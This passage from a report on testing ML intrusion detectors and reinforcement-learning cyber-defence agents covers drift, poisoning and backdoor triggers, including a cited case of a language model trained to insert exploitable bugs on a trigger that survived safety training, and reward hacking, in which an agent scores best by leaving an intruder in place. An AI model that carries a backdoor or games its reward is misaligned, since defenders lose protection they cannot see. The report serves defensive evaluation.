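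*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a far larger effect in the related task of finding vulnerable code. One model's F1 score fell from 68% on a popular benchmark to about 3% after researchers removed duplicates and wrongly labelled samples. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect detector scores 100%, or 1.

### Drift and the date-based split

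Even accurate training data can become less representative as attacks or normal activity change, which is called drift. For example, attackers may switch tools, or a company may move its payroll to a new supplier or let staff work from home.

The usual way to test a detector hides this because researchers shuffle all their records before setting some aside. The training set then includes records from every month, even ones later than those in the test, and probably a relative of every malware family in the test. A deployed detector never has examples from the future. Researchers can reproduce that condition by splitting the records by date, training the detector on everything before a certain day and testing it on what came after.

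Pendlebury and colleagues compared random and time-ordered splits on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of which were malware. They rebuilt one well-known detector, DREBIN, and used the original implementation of another, MaMaDroid. With a random split, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. They also warned that if a dataset's harmless apps and malware come from different years, a classifier can do well by learning to tell old apps from new ones.

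Some detectors decay more slowly. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of EMBER, a detector of Windows malware, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a steeper decline for detectors of the throwaway web addresses that some malware generates to contact its controller, with error rates rising sharply within one or two years.

Drift can also make a detector's alarm threshold wrong while the detector still ranks events fairly well. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the Monday to Thursday traffic in CICIDS2017 and replayed Friday's traffic to it. The detector still tended to score attacks higher than normal traffic, but with its threshold fixed in advance it caught only 8% of the attacks. Friday's attacks were of types that had not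 occurred earlier in the week, so the result reflects both the passage of time and the new attack types.

Zaro separated those two effects by training on the earlier 70% of each attack type and testing on the rest. Three detectors that had caught almost 100% of attacks in a random split still caught between 96.2% and 99.8%, but their false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. If the company's rate rose in the same proportion, from 0.1% to 0.16%, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct instead of 9%. That is still above the original 1% break-even point for isolating a laptop, but even further below the 17% for the payment server.

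Five days of traffic provide little evidence about drift over a year. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift however one splits it. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports a test on a live network, using a large corporation's internet-facing services. In the group of traffic that had changed most, 19% of newer samples fell outside the learned pattern, compared with 1% of historical ones.

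### Poisoned records and hidden triggers

In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts training data or feedback. Crude poisoning makes a detector worse overall, which its owner may notice. A subtler kind plants a backdoor, using a few training records that link an unusual pattern, the trigger, with the label "benign". The detector learns this link along with the genuine ones and later lets through attacks that carry the trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because their records don't contain the trigger.

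The attacker may not need access to the company's systems. Malware detectors need regular retraining on new samples, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies external and crowdsourced threat feeds as a way for attackers to get samples into the training data. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies samples but does not control their labels. The labels can all be correct, so a label audit may find nothing wrong.

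Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, measured how little corruption this takes. They planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tried to remove them. The table shows how often brute-force attacks, such as repeated password guessing, went undetected when they carried the backdoor's trigger.

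| Share of training data corrupted | Trigger success before the defence | Trigger success after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed. If the company trained its detector on its own 100,000 checks a day, a 0.005% share would be five records a day.

The defence needs a small set of records the defender trusts. The defender trains a clean reference model on them, then alters one traffic statistic at a time and looks for any that affects the suspect model much more than the reference. After identifying a likely trigger, the defender switches off the neurons that respond to it most strongly and briefly retrains the suspect model on clean data.

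This worked well at four of the five levels. At 0.005%, the lowest level at which the trigger always succeeded, about a quarter of the attacks still got through, and the reason is unclear. A defender who doesn't know how many records an attacker corrupted can't tell which row of the table applies. In one test, the comparison ranked the true trigger second, behind a statistic that nobody had tampered with. Spelter and colleagues tried the method on only one dataset and one type of model.

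A detector can have a similar weakness without any poisoning. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a commercial antivirus program that had learned to associate certain sequences of characters with harmless files. Researchers who discovered this could get malware past the program by adding such a sequence. Checking who supplied the data would not have prevented the weakness, because the association came from genuine files.

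### LLM agents and inherited corruption

A company using an LLM agent usually cannot inspect the model's training data, because the model's developer collected it and seldom publishes it. Much of the text comes from the public web, and Ghanem cites research showing that an attacker can poison web-scale training collections at modest cost. Ghanem also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs when a trigger appeared, and the model kept doing so after further training meant to make it safe.

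The company can still check the data it adds itself, such as past incident reports used for further training or documents the agent looks up while working. For everything else, it has to rely on the agent's behaviour in tests. Public benchmarks make poor tests because they may be in the model's training data, along with articles that discuss the answers. A date-based test of an LLM agent therefore needs incidents that happened after the model's training data ends, ideally unpublished ones.

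Hoffman gives the example of an antivirus vendor that updates one model with data from many clients, so events on one company's network can change how well the product protects an unrelated government department. Buying several tools doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because even competing vendors may train them on the same public datasets, threat feeds and web pages. If an attacker poisons one of these sources, every tool trained on it can miss the same attacks.

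Ghanem expresses the danger with a formula from the study of software failures. Ghanem applies it to a model that writes code and another that checks it, but it works equally well for two detectors. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the probabilities that each detector misses an attack $x$, and suppose that for any given attack the two misses are independent. Averaged over all attacks, the probability that both miss is

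$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[m_1]\,\mathbb{E}[m_2] + \operatorname{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same attacks tend to be hard for both detectors. Suppose each detector misses 1% of ordinary attacks, both have learned to ignore any attack that carries a certain trigger, and one attack in 100 carries it. Each detector then misses about 2% of all attacks. About 1% of attacks get past both, which is 25 times the 0.04% found by multiplying the two rates. An attacker who knows the trigger would use it in every attack, and both detectors would miss them all.

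Nobody has measured how often security tools from different vendors fail together because they share training data. The nearest evidence is an experiment, cited by Ghanem, in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests much more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. A handwritten rule, such as one that blocks logins after ten wrong passwords, isn't trained on the shared data, so gaps in that data can't affect it, but it covers only the cases its author thought of.

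### Six checks, in order

The company should first establish the data's provenance: who collected it, on what network and when, how they decided on the labels, and who else could add records. Published descriptions may not be enough to establish this. *SoK* (2026), a review of where the labels in 14 encrypted-traffic datasets came from, found that one dataset's download contained 123,000 sessions in 41 classes, although its paper described 120,000 in 40. Provenance can show that the data came from a test network or an open feed, but not that any particular label is right.

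Next, analysts audit the labels. They take a random sample from every class, including the rare ones, and compare each label with the original packets or logs. They sample by class because a random sample of the whole dataset would contain almost nothing but benign traffic and the most common attacks.

Software can help find suspicious labels, but it does badly when the errors follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, reports that an automated method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model behind it had learned the same mistaken convention. The labels in CICIDS2017, which depended on addresses and times, also had errors that followed a pattern. Human reviewers can't correct the label of an attack that left no visible trace in the records.

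Once the labels are sound, the company removes duplicates and tests the detector on data split by date. It must fix the alarm threshold before the test period, because *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that tuning a detector on the test period gives it information it would not have in use. The company must also repeat the test with several split dates, because results can vary with the date chosen. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) reports average scores over several split dates of 0.72 for DREBIN and 0.70 for a deep-learning version of it, but the scores varied by 0.06 and 0.10 from date to date, so testing on a single date could have reversed the ranking. The test shows only how the detector would have performed under changes that have already happened, and the next change may be larger.

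The fourth check is whether the training data covers the company's actual network. The company lists its types of machine, services and regular events, such as the nightly backup and the monthly invoice run, and looks for each in the data. If the data includes office laptops but no payment server, it can support giving the agent authority over the laptops only.

The company should also test the detector on a labelled sample of its own traffic, because results often don't transfer. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), four classifiers were nearly perfect on one dataset and no better than chance on others. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest trained on either of two datasets did much worse on the other. The datasets shared only seven features,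 though, so some of the drop came from the missing information. Good coverage shows that the detector has learned what is normal for this network, but local records contain few serious attacks, so they are weaker evidence of how many it will catch.

Tests for poisoning, such as the comparison with a clean reference model, come fifth because they depend on having data with a known history. Finding a trigger is strong evidence of a problem. An unsuccessful search proves little, especially since Spelter and colleagues found that triggers combining two statistics could work with even less corruption than those using one. If the company limits who can add training records and keeps dated copies of the dataset, it can at least return to a version from before the corruption.

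The last step is to set a schedule for retraining. Retraining once a year may be too slow, because the improvements that detectors in *DRIFT* gained from training on recent data faded within a year or two. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that performance could remain uneven even with retraining. The company can retrain early if its false-positive rate rises, but a warning of drift does not prove that the new model is better than the old one. Each retraining also gives attackers another chance to poison the data, and by then the agent's own actions will have influenced some of the labels. The new model should therefore go through the earlier checks and outperform the old one on recent data before replacing it.

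### Attacks with no precedent

Ligo and colleagues argue that an agent trained on labelled attacks can defend only against attacks similar to earlier ones. They say no amount of labelled data can prepare it for what the writer Nassim Taleb calls black swans, events too unusual to predict from the past.

Zaro's main experiment tests a mild version of this claim. Zaro removed one family of attacks from the training data, trained four detectors on the rest and measured how much of the missing family each detector caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign traffic. Across six families, each removed in turn, the best detector, a random forest, caught an average of 76.2% and the worst, a neural network, caught 22.8%. All four caught nearly 100% of known attacks.

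Similarity to attacks in the training data explains much of the pattern. Every detector caught floods of traffic from many machines at once without having seen any in training, probably because the training data still included floods from single machines. Results could also depend on chance, as one neural network caught 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet traffic in one training run and none in the other four. Security researchers already knew these attacks well, so an attack that is new to them too could be even harder to detect.

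One reply is anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can detect new attacks as easily as old ones. In Zaro's test, though, the two anomaly detectors caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. Normal traffic includes many odd but harmless events, so to stay within the limit on false positives, the detectors could flag an attack only if it looked stranger than 99% of normal traffic. The company's detector flags only 0.1% of healthy machines, and an anomaly detector held to that limit would catch even fewer attacks.

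Ligo and colleagues themselves suggest simulation as another response. Designers can invent attacks that have never happened and label them with certainty, but they still have to think of them, and the simulated network has to resemble the real one. Varying old attacks is not enough. When Zaro altered known attacks to help them evade detection, using only changes a real attacker could plausibly make, the four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them. The neural network caught 94.6% of these altered attacks but only 22.8% of attacks from the unfamiliar families.

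## Checking the simulated network an agent was trained in

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no archive of labelled records to audit. It learned from events in a cyber gym, where a program generated every alert, user and attack, so the gym is its training data. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It defines the training environment as everything except the agent: the machines, the people using them and the intruder. If any of these is unrealistic, the agent can learn habits that fail on a real network.

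Training on the real network would be impractical as well as risky. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual algorithms need thousands or even millions of rounds of training, each of which starts by resetting the network to a known state. A working office's network can't be reset that often. Training would also take too long, since an agent making one decision every 30 seconds would need almost two years to take 2 million steps. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a summary of British defence research, reports that training is more than 1,000 times faster in simulation than in a real system.

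### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network into a form a learning algorithm can use, by deciding what the agent observes, which actions it can choose, how time passes and what earns a reward. An agent trained on the company's live network would have no virtualisation gap, but it could still have a modelling gap if its observations left out an important log.

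Simulated users are easy to neglect because they neither attack nor defend. Suppose the company trains its agent in a gym that uses the correct cost for each lost sale but sends the payment server only a tenth of the real number of customers. Wrongly isolating the server then costs £20,000 in the simulation instead of £200,000, and the break-even probability falls from 17% to 2%. Since 9% of alarms are right, the agent would learn to isolate the server at every alarm. Doing so on the real network would cost the company about £92,000 per alarm on average.

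Training against attackers that always follow the same script can also leave a defender vulnerable to other strategies. BAE Systems stopped the defender that had won CAGE 2 from learning further and trained new attackers against it, as part of Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a four-year British defence research programme that ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* reports that the defender was highly exploitable by attackers whose strategies differed from the scripted ones.

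The most obvious fault in the modelling gap is an observation that no real defender could have, which participants in the workshop called "magic". Oesch and colleagues give an example from CAGE 2. By default, the defender receives one entry for whether the attacker has just scanned or exploited a machine and another for how far the attacker controls it. The simulator copies both from its own records. A real network has no such records, so the company would have to fill in the entries from its detector's alarms, 91% of which are false. An agent that had always received reliable entries would keep restoring healthy machines.

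Oesch and colleagues hid some of the attacker's actions at rates they considered realistic. The defending agent noticed a new user account half the time, a new process 15% of the time and a new session 5% of the time. These probabilities affected how well the agent performed, so the researchers warned that an agent trained with the wrong ones may fail in use.

Time is also hard to model. In many gyms the attacker and defender take turns, which can change what an agent learns. The intruder gets one move for each of the defender's, so it makes only two moves while the agent spends one turn inspecting a machine and the next restoring it. On the company's network, restoring the payment server takes hours, and an intruder elsewhere can keep working throughout. Most gyms also end each episode after a fixed number of steps, whereas some intruders wait for months before acting. Hicks and colleagues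 recommend giving actions realistic durations and letting events overlap.

### From the simulator to a cyber range

A cyber range is an isolated practice network of virtual machines. It emulates a real network by running real operating systems and software, whereas a simulator only calculates what the machines would do. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained agents for 2 million steps in a simulator, then had them defend a 37-machine cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

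An automated attack tool had two hours to break into the machines. Every 30 seconds, the defending agent could shut a machine down, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. At every step, the agent received a penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the agent had shut down or isolated. In some episodes the attacker took the fastest path to the payroll server, and in others it explored more widely. In about half of the conditions, software imitated staff sending emails and opening files.

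Nyberg and colleagues tested two agents, one trained with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed ones. They compared the agents with a handwritten rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing logs. The table gives the average cost per episode with simulated staff present, where lower is better.

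| Defender | Attacker heading for the payroll server | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Handwritten rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some wrong alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with perfect alerts did worse than no defence. It kept the attacker out better than any other automated defender, but almost nine-tenths of its cost came from machines the agent itself had shut down or isolated. Training with some wrong alerts made the other agent more cautious, and that agent beat both the rule and doing nothing against the exploring attacker. Even so, its training had been too clean. The range's false-alert rate was 1.7% without simulated staff and 3.3% with them, and adding the staff raised this agent's cost against the direct attacker by about 80%.

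Only five people took part, so their scores are a rough guide. The ranking also depends on the scoring's heavy penalty for disruption. With staff present, harm from intrusions would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the more cautious agent to beat doing nothing against the direct attacker.

Nyberg and colleagues also describe problems they had setting up and running the range. Their first version of the isolation command cut off the monitoring software too, so the agent received no further alerts from any machine it isolated. Some commands failed because a message queue was full, but the agent's records listed them as successful. Simulated staff switched machines back on after the agent had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. An agent can't learn to handle these problems in a simulator where every command works and nobody interferes.

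To test transfer, ARCD moved agents trained in PrimAITE, a simulator more detailed than Yawning Titan, first to an emulated network called Imaginary Yak and then to PalisAIDE, the programme's most realistic environment. Hicks and colleagues describe the move to PalisAIDE as a partial success that took a great deal of engineering. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* attributes some of the difficulty to differences in how the two environments were configured, but gives no scores. The programme therefore showed that such a transfer is possible, but not how much of their skill agents keep. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate for an earlier transfer, in 2021, when the developers of CybORG moved agents from their simulator to a matching emulator.

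ARCD also covered more than office-style networks. The engineering company BMT put trained agents on a replica of a warship's control system, using software to translate between the agents and the equipment.

### Networks of a different shape

Real computer networks change whenever someone adds a laptop or retires a server. A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, with some assigned to each machine, so an agent built on one no longer matches the computer network after such a change.

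*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents an agent without this limit. The agent turns its observations into a graph of the network and condenses the graph into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. It then picks one of five general instructions, such as restoring the most compromised machine, and a separate program uses the alerts to decide which machine that is.

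They tested the design in CAGE 4, a later competition in which five agents each guard a different part of a network. Four parts have up to 16 machines each, and the fifth has up to 48. The scores below are averages over 100 episodes, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Defenders | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −6,650 |
| Agents acting at random | −5,150 |
| Five standard agents, trained separately | −2,825 |
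| Five agents of the new design, trained separately | −2,773 |
| One agent of the new design, copied to all five parts | −2,048 |

Agents of the new design also acted in only 6% to 7% of steps, while the standard agents acted in about a third. But the single agent had trained on the same five parts of the network it later defended. Its score shows that one policy can defend networks of several sizes, though it is weak evidence of how well the agent would defend a network it had never encountered.

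The design is also somewhat imprecise. If two machines show the same signs of compromise, the program picks whichever comes first in its list, even if one is a spare laptop and the other is the payment server. Dudman and Bull note that CAGE 4 gives the agent no information for setting priorities, and that a more detailed environment would allow better targeting.

Other ARCD projects did test agents on unfamiliar networks. The company Trustworthy AI used the language model GPT-4 to generate 80 network layouts, trained agents on 60 of them and tested them on the other 20. Miles reports that performance on unfamiliar layouts improved as the number of training layouts grew. The Smith Institute trained agents on a network of 9 machines, and those agents won 88.4% of their contests on a network of 50. Layouts are easy to generate, but both projects tested their agents in simulation, so faults in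 the simulators could have affected both training and testing. Generated layouts may also lack the oddities of a real office, such as a laptop that sends out the invoices.

Such results are difficult to compare. According to *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), some studies don't report how far performance falls on an unfamiliar network, and some change several things at once. Some use other measures. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents between simulators and into emulated machines without retraining them. In the emulated machines, the agents behaved much like ones trained there, with a divergence of 0.085 on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. However, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar success, and a defending agent must also tell attackers from staff.

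### Stronger attackers and more realistic training

If training against a fixed attacker makes a defender brittle, one remedy is to train attackers and defenders against each other. BAE Systems did this after finding this weakness in the CAGE 2 winner. It measured exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to those that work best against the defender. In CAGE 2, the new training method cut exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50. A score of zero or below means the attacker found no better tactics than its current ones.

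The method takes a lot of computing time because it repeatedly trains new attackers against the latest defenders. Frazer-Nash lists the long running times as a bottleneck that a follow-up project was trying to remove. The attackers are also limited to moves that the simulator contains, so if it doesn't include stolen passwords, training can't produce an attacker that uses one.

Du and Kiekintveld instead made the training network more realistic, training a defender directly on eight emulated machines that ran real services with known weaknesses while scripted users browsed websites, queried a database and moved files. An episode took about eight minutes, and restoring the machines afterwards took another 35 to 90 seconds. Even with eight copies of the network running in parallel for three days, the agent could have completed only about 4,000 episodes. It therefore learned to predict the network's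 behaviour from data collected on the running machines, and did most of its practice inside the resulting model, which is itself a kind of simulator.

After three days, the agent's average loss was 48 against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. The better of two standard learning methods lost 102 and 76, and a handwritten set of rules lost 138 and 88. The agent also learned from how long its actions actually took. Isolating a machine took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six seconds, so the agent came to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally useful. The tests used the same two scripted attackers as the training, and nobody has tried the agent on a production network.

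Training this way also ties the agent to one small network, and the company would have to build and maintain a copy of its own. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats the burden of retraining as a reason to build agents that tolerate change. Most companies would do better to train mostly in a fast simulator with many layouts and attackers, and to use a smaller emulated network to find where the simulator is wrong. Hicks and colleagues similarly advise checking a simple simulator against realistic systems before adding detail to it.

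### A checklist for comparing the simulator with the network

The most direct check is to run the same attacks, user activity and defensive actions in the simulator and in an emulated copy of the company's network, then compare the results. There is no accepted standard for how closely they should match. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator that Nyberg and colleagues used, notes that such comparisons have little precedent. The company can still ask the vendor for evidence on each of these points:

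1. **Machines.** The simulator should include every type of machine the agent may act on, along with the services that depend on it.
2. **Users.** Simulated logins, sales and maintenance should match a month of the company's own logs. Isolating a busy machine should interrupt somebody's work.
3. **Attackers.** Training should include several strategies and some attackers that change tactics partway through. Testing should include strategies that the agent has not met, as well as quiet periods with no attack.
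4. **Observations.** Engineers should trace each input to a log or tool that the company really has, and retrain the agent without any input they can't trace. False and missed alerts should be as common in training as they are on the network.
5. **Actions.** Someone should try every command on the emulated copy and confirm that it works, that monitoring continues afterwards and that the agent finds out when a command fails.
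6. **Timing.** Each action should take as long in the simulator as it does in the emulated copy, and the attacker should be able to keep moving in the meantime.
7. **Changes to the network.** The vendor should add and remove machines and report how far the agent's score falls, using layouts that were not part of its training.
8. **Simple comparisons.** The vendor should run a defender that does nothing and a basic handwritten rule in both environments. If the agent beats them in the simulator but loses to them in the emulated copy, its simulator score is no basis for giving it authority. The do-nothing defender can also expose a broken test: Nyberg and colleagues credited their agents with stopping attacks for several rounds before it revealed that the attack tool had malfunctioned.

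## Choosing the reward that training pursues

Even in a realistic simulator, an agent learns only what its reward encourages. Training needs one number after each step, so designers have to put all the defence's aims on the same scale, including keeping intruders out, keeping staff at work and avoiding needless repairs. Nyberg and colleagues note that researchers usually penalise an agent for its own actions, typically in proportion to the disruption they cause, because otherwise the task would be trivial. Without a penalty for isolating machines, an agent could isolate all of them.

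Putting penalties on one scale determines how much each counts relative to the others. In CAGE 2, the penalty for restoring a machine is 1 point, the same as for leaving an ordinary machine under the attacker's control for ten steps. Bates and colleagues point out other weightings that are hard to defend. The penalty per step is the same for losing control of the operational server as for losing an enterprise server, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to stopping the factory. The penalty for losing an ordinary machine beside the operational server is no larger than for losing a user's machine at the far end of the network.

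### When leaving the intruder scores best

Suppose the vendor of the company's agent borrows the CAGE 2 penalties. An intruder has stolen the password to a laptop and takes over the laptop every five steps if the agent keeps restoring it. Each step that the intruder controls the laptop carries a 1% chance of a break-in to the payment server. The agent always restores the server immediately, so each break-in incurs a 2-point penalty, with 1 point for a step under the intruder's control and 1 for the restoration. The table compares the expected penalties over 100 steps, ignoring discounting.

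| Source of penalty | Leave the laptop alone | Restore it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder controls the laptop | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 |
| Agent restores the laptop | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Intruder breaks into the server | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Total | 12 | 22.4 |

The higher-scoring policy leaves the intruder on the laptop and accepts about one break-in to the payment server every 100 steps. Restoring the laptop pays only if

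$$k\,(c + qL) > R$$

where $k$ is the number of clean steps that each restoration buys (here 4), $c$ is the penalty for a step of intrusion, $q$ is the chance per step of a break-in to the server, $L$ is the cost of that break-in and $R$ is the cost of restoring the laptop. The left side comes to 0.48 and the right side is 1.

The company's own estimates reverse the result. If restoring a laptop costs £500, the same as wrongly isolating one, and a break-in to the payment server costs £1,000,000, the penalty for the break-in should be 2,000 points, a thousand times the 2 points the vendor borrowed. The left side then rises to 80.4, and the agent should restore the laptop every time.

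When an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, researchers call it reward exploitation or reward hacking. Better training can't prevent it here, because the agent that ignores the intruder scores higher. The penalties also stay fixed after training, so a later change in the company's priorities won't by itself correct them.

Published gyms contain similar oddities. According to Bates and colleagues, Yawning Titan's original reward gives a 0.5 bonus for doing nothing and penalises compromised machines only once they exceed 30% of the network. Under these two rules alone, an agent guarding ten machines would earn 0.5 points per step for doing nothing while an intruder held three of them. The agent loses 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring one, although disconnecting a machine usually does less harm than wiping it. Bates and colleagues found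 no clear justification for these values.

### A charge missing from the documentation

The CAGE 4 simulator deducts a point from the reward whenever a defender orders a restoration, a penalty that users could easily miss because the reward tables in the competition's documentation omit it. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined its effect on two published defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 27.3% of H-MARL's. KEEP ordered about 77 restorations per episode and H-MARL about 37, so most of the apparent difference in quality, 40.3 of the 50.9 points between their scores, comes from this penalty.

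The simulator also deducts a point for restorations that never happen. A restoration takes five steps, and the simulator ignores new orders to an agent that is still busy, but it still deducts the point if the ignored order was to restore. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL, the defender's score fell by 146 points, even though it carried out exactly the same actions on the network.

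### Adjusting the numbers

Language models can now propose rewards, but a person still has to check the values. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) started from an expert's reward for a simulated network of 15 machines, where the defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The expert's reward subtracted 20 points for each decoy. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a more "proactive" defender, the model's reward added 20 points for each decoy and penalised inaction. After a further request to keep some penalty on decoys, the model's reward subtracted 5 points for each.

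They measured how many steps passed before the attacker first did serious damage, and reported the number that 95% of episodes exceeded. With the standard values for the attacker's moves, this was 15 steps for the expert's reward and 11 for both of the model's rewards. The 5-point penalty did best with the values meant to represent a stealthy attacker (18 steps, against 13 for the expert's reward) and an aggressive one (15 against 10). However, the attacker followed the same script throughout, and only the points attached to its moves during training changed. The experiment therefore compares nine rewards against one attacker. Each reward was tested on 50 episodes, so each reported figure depends on the worst two or three.

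Designers also add small bonuses to speed up learning, which can change which policy scores best. Potential-based shaping avoids this in theory. The designer assigns every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as a higher value for a safer network, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, nearly all of these additions cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

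The starting value $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and discounting makes the final term negligible in a long episode, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Shaping therefore also preserves any badly chosen trade-off between outcomes in the original reward. Bates and colleagues add that it is an open question whether designers can construct a suitable $\Phi$ when the agent sees only part of the network.

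Shaping doesn't always help. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained agents in CAGE 2 with PPO, the learning algorithm most often used for these agents. Against the B-line attacker, the agents lost an average of 21.5 points per episode without shaping, 24.7 with the best version of potential-based shaping, and 17.9 with another method. In that method, a language model gave advice during training on how to respond to newly compromised machines, and the agent received a bonus of up to 0.01 for following it. These bonuses aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, although their small size limits the effect of bad advice.

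### Five rewards compared

Bates and colleagues tested a more drastic remedy, replacing dense rewards with sparse ones. A dense reward changes at almost every step as machines are compromised or recover, while a sparse reward is zero except in a few chosen situations. They compared five rewards in Yawning Titan and four of them in MiniCAGE.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, at each step | MiniCAGE, at each step |
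|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense | As simple dense, less 0.5 for restoring, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

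For each setting, they trained 25 agents from scratch and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In Yawning Titan, they varied the network size, the available actions and the order in which the attacker and defender moved.

Agents trained on different rewards need a common yardstick, because a total of +80 on one scale can't be compared with −600 on another. Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines instead. A count at the end of each step would miss some of them, since an attacker may take a machine and the defender may restore it within the same step. Their score for step $t$ is therefore

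$$\text{Score}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{during}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

where $m_t^{\text{during}}$ and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ are the numbers of compromised machines partway through the step and at its end. If three machines are compromised before the defender restores one, the score is 3, not 2. Lower scores are better.

They also measured how badly things go when they go badly. For this they averaged the scores in the worst 5% of episodes:

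$$\text{Worst case} = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \ge x_{0.95}\right]$$

Here $X$ is an episode's average score and $x_{0.95}$ is the value that only 5% of episodes reach or exceed. An appendix describes the same figure as covering the worst 5% of policies rather than episodes. The difference matters to a buyer, who can reject a bad policy after testing it but can't avoid bad episodes.

The next table gives the results in Yawning Titan with decoys available, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines.

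| Reward | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order | Overall | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Simple dense | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 10.29 | 10.90 |

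The table's row for the complex dense reward contains a mistake. Its scores for the three turn orders average 7.63, not the 6.21 given, and the paper's breakdown by network size gives an average of 8.73 compromised machines on a network that has only five. The scores for each turn order are therefore probably too high, but the simple dense reward, whose figures are consistent, also did far worse than the two best sparse rewards.

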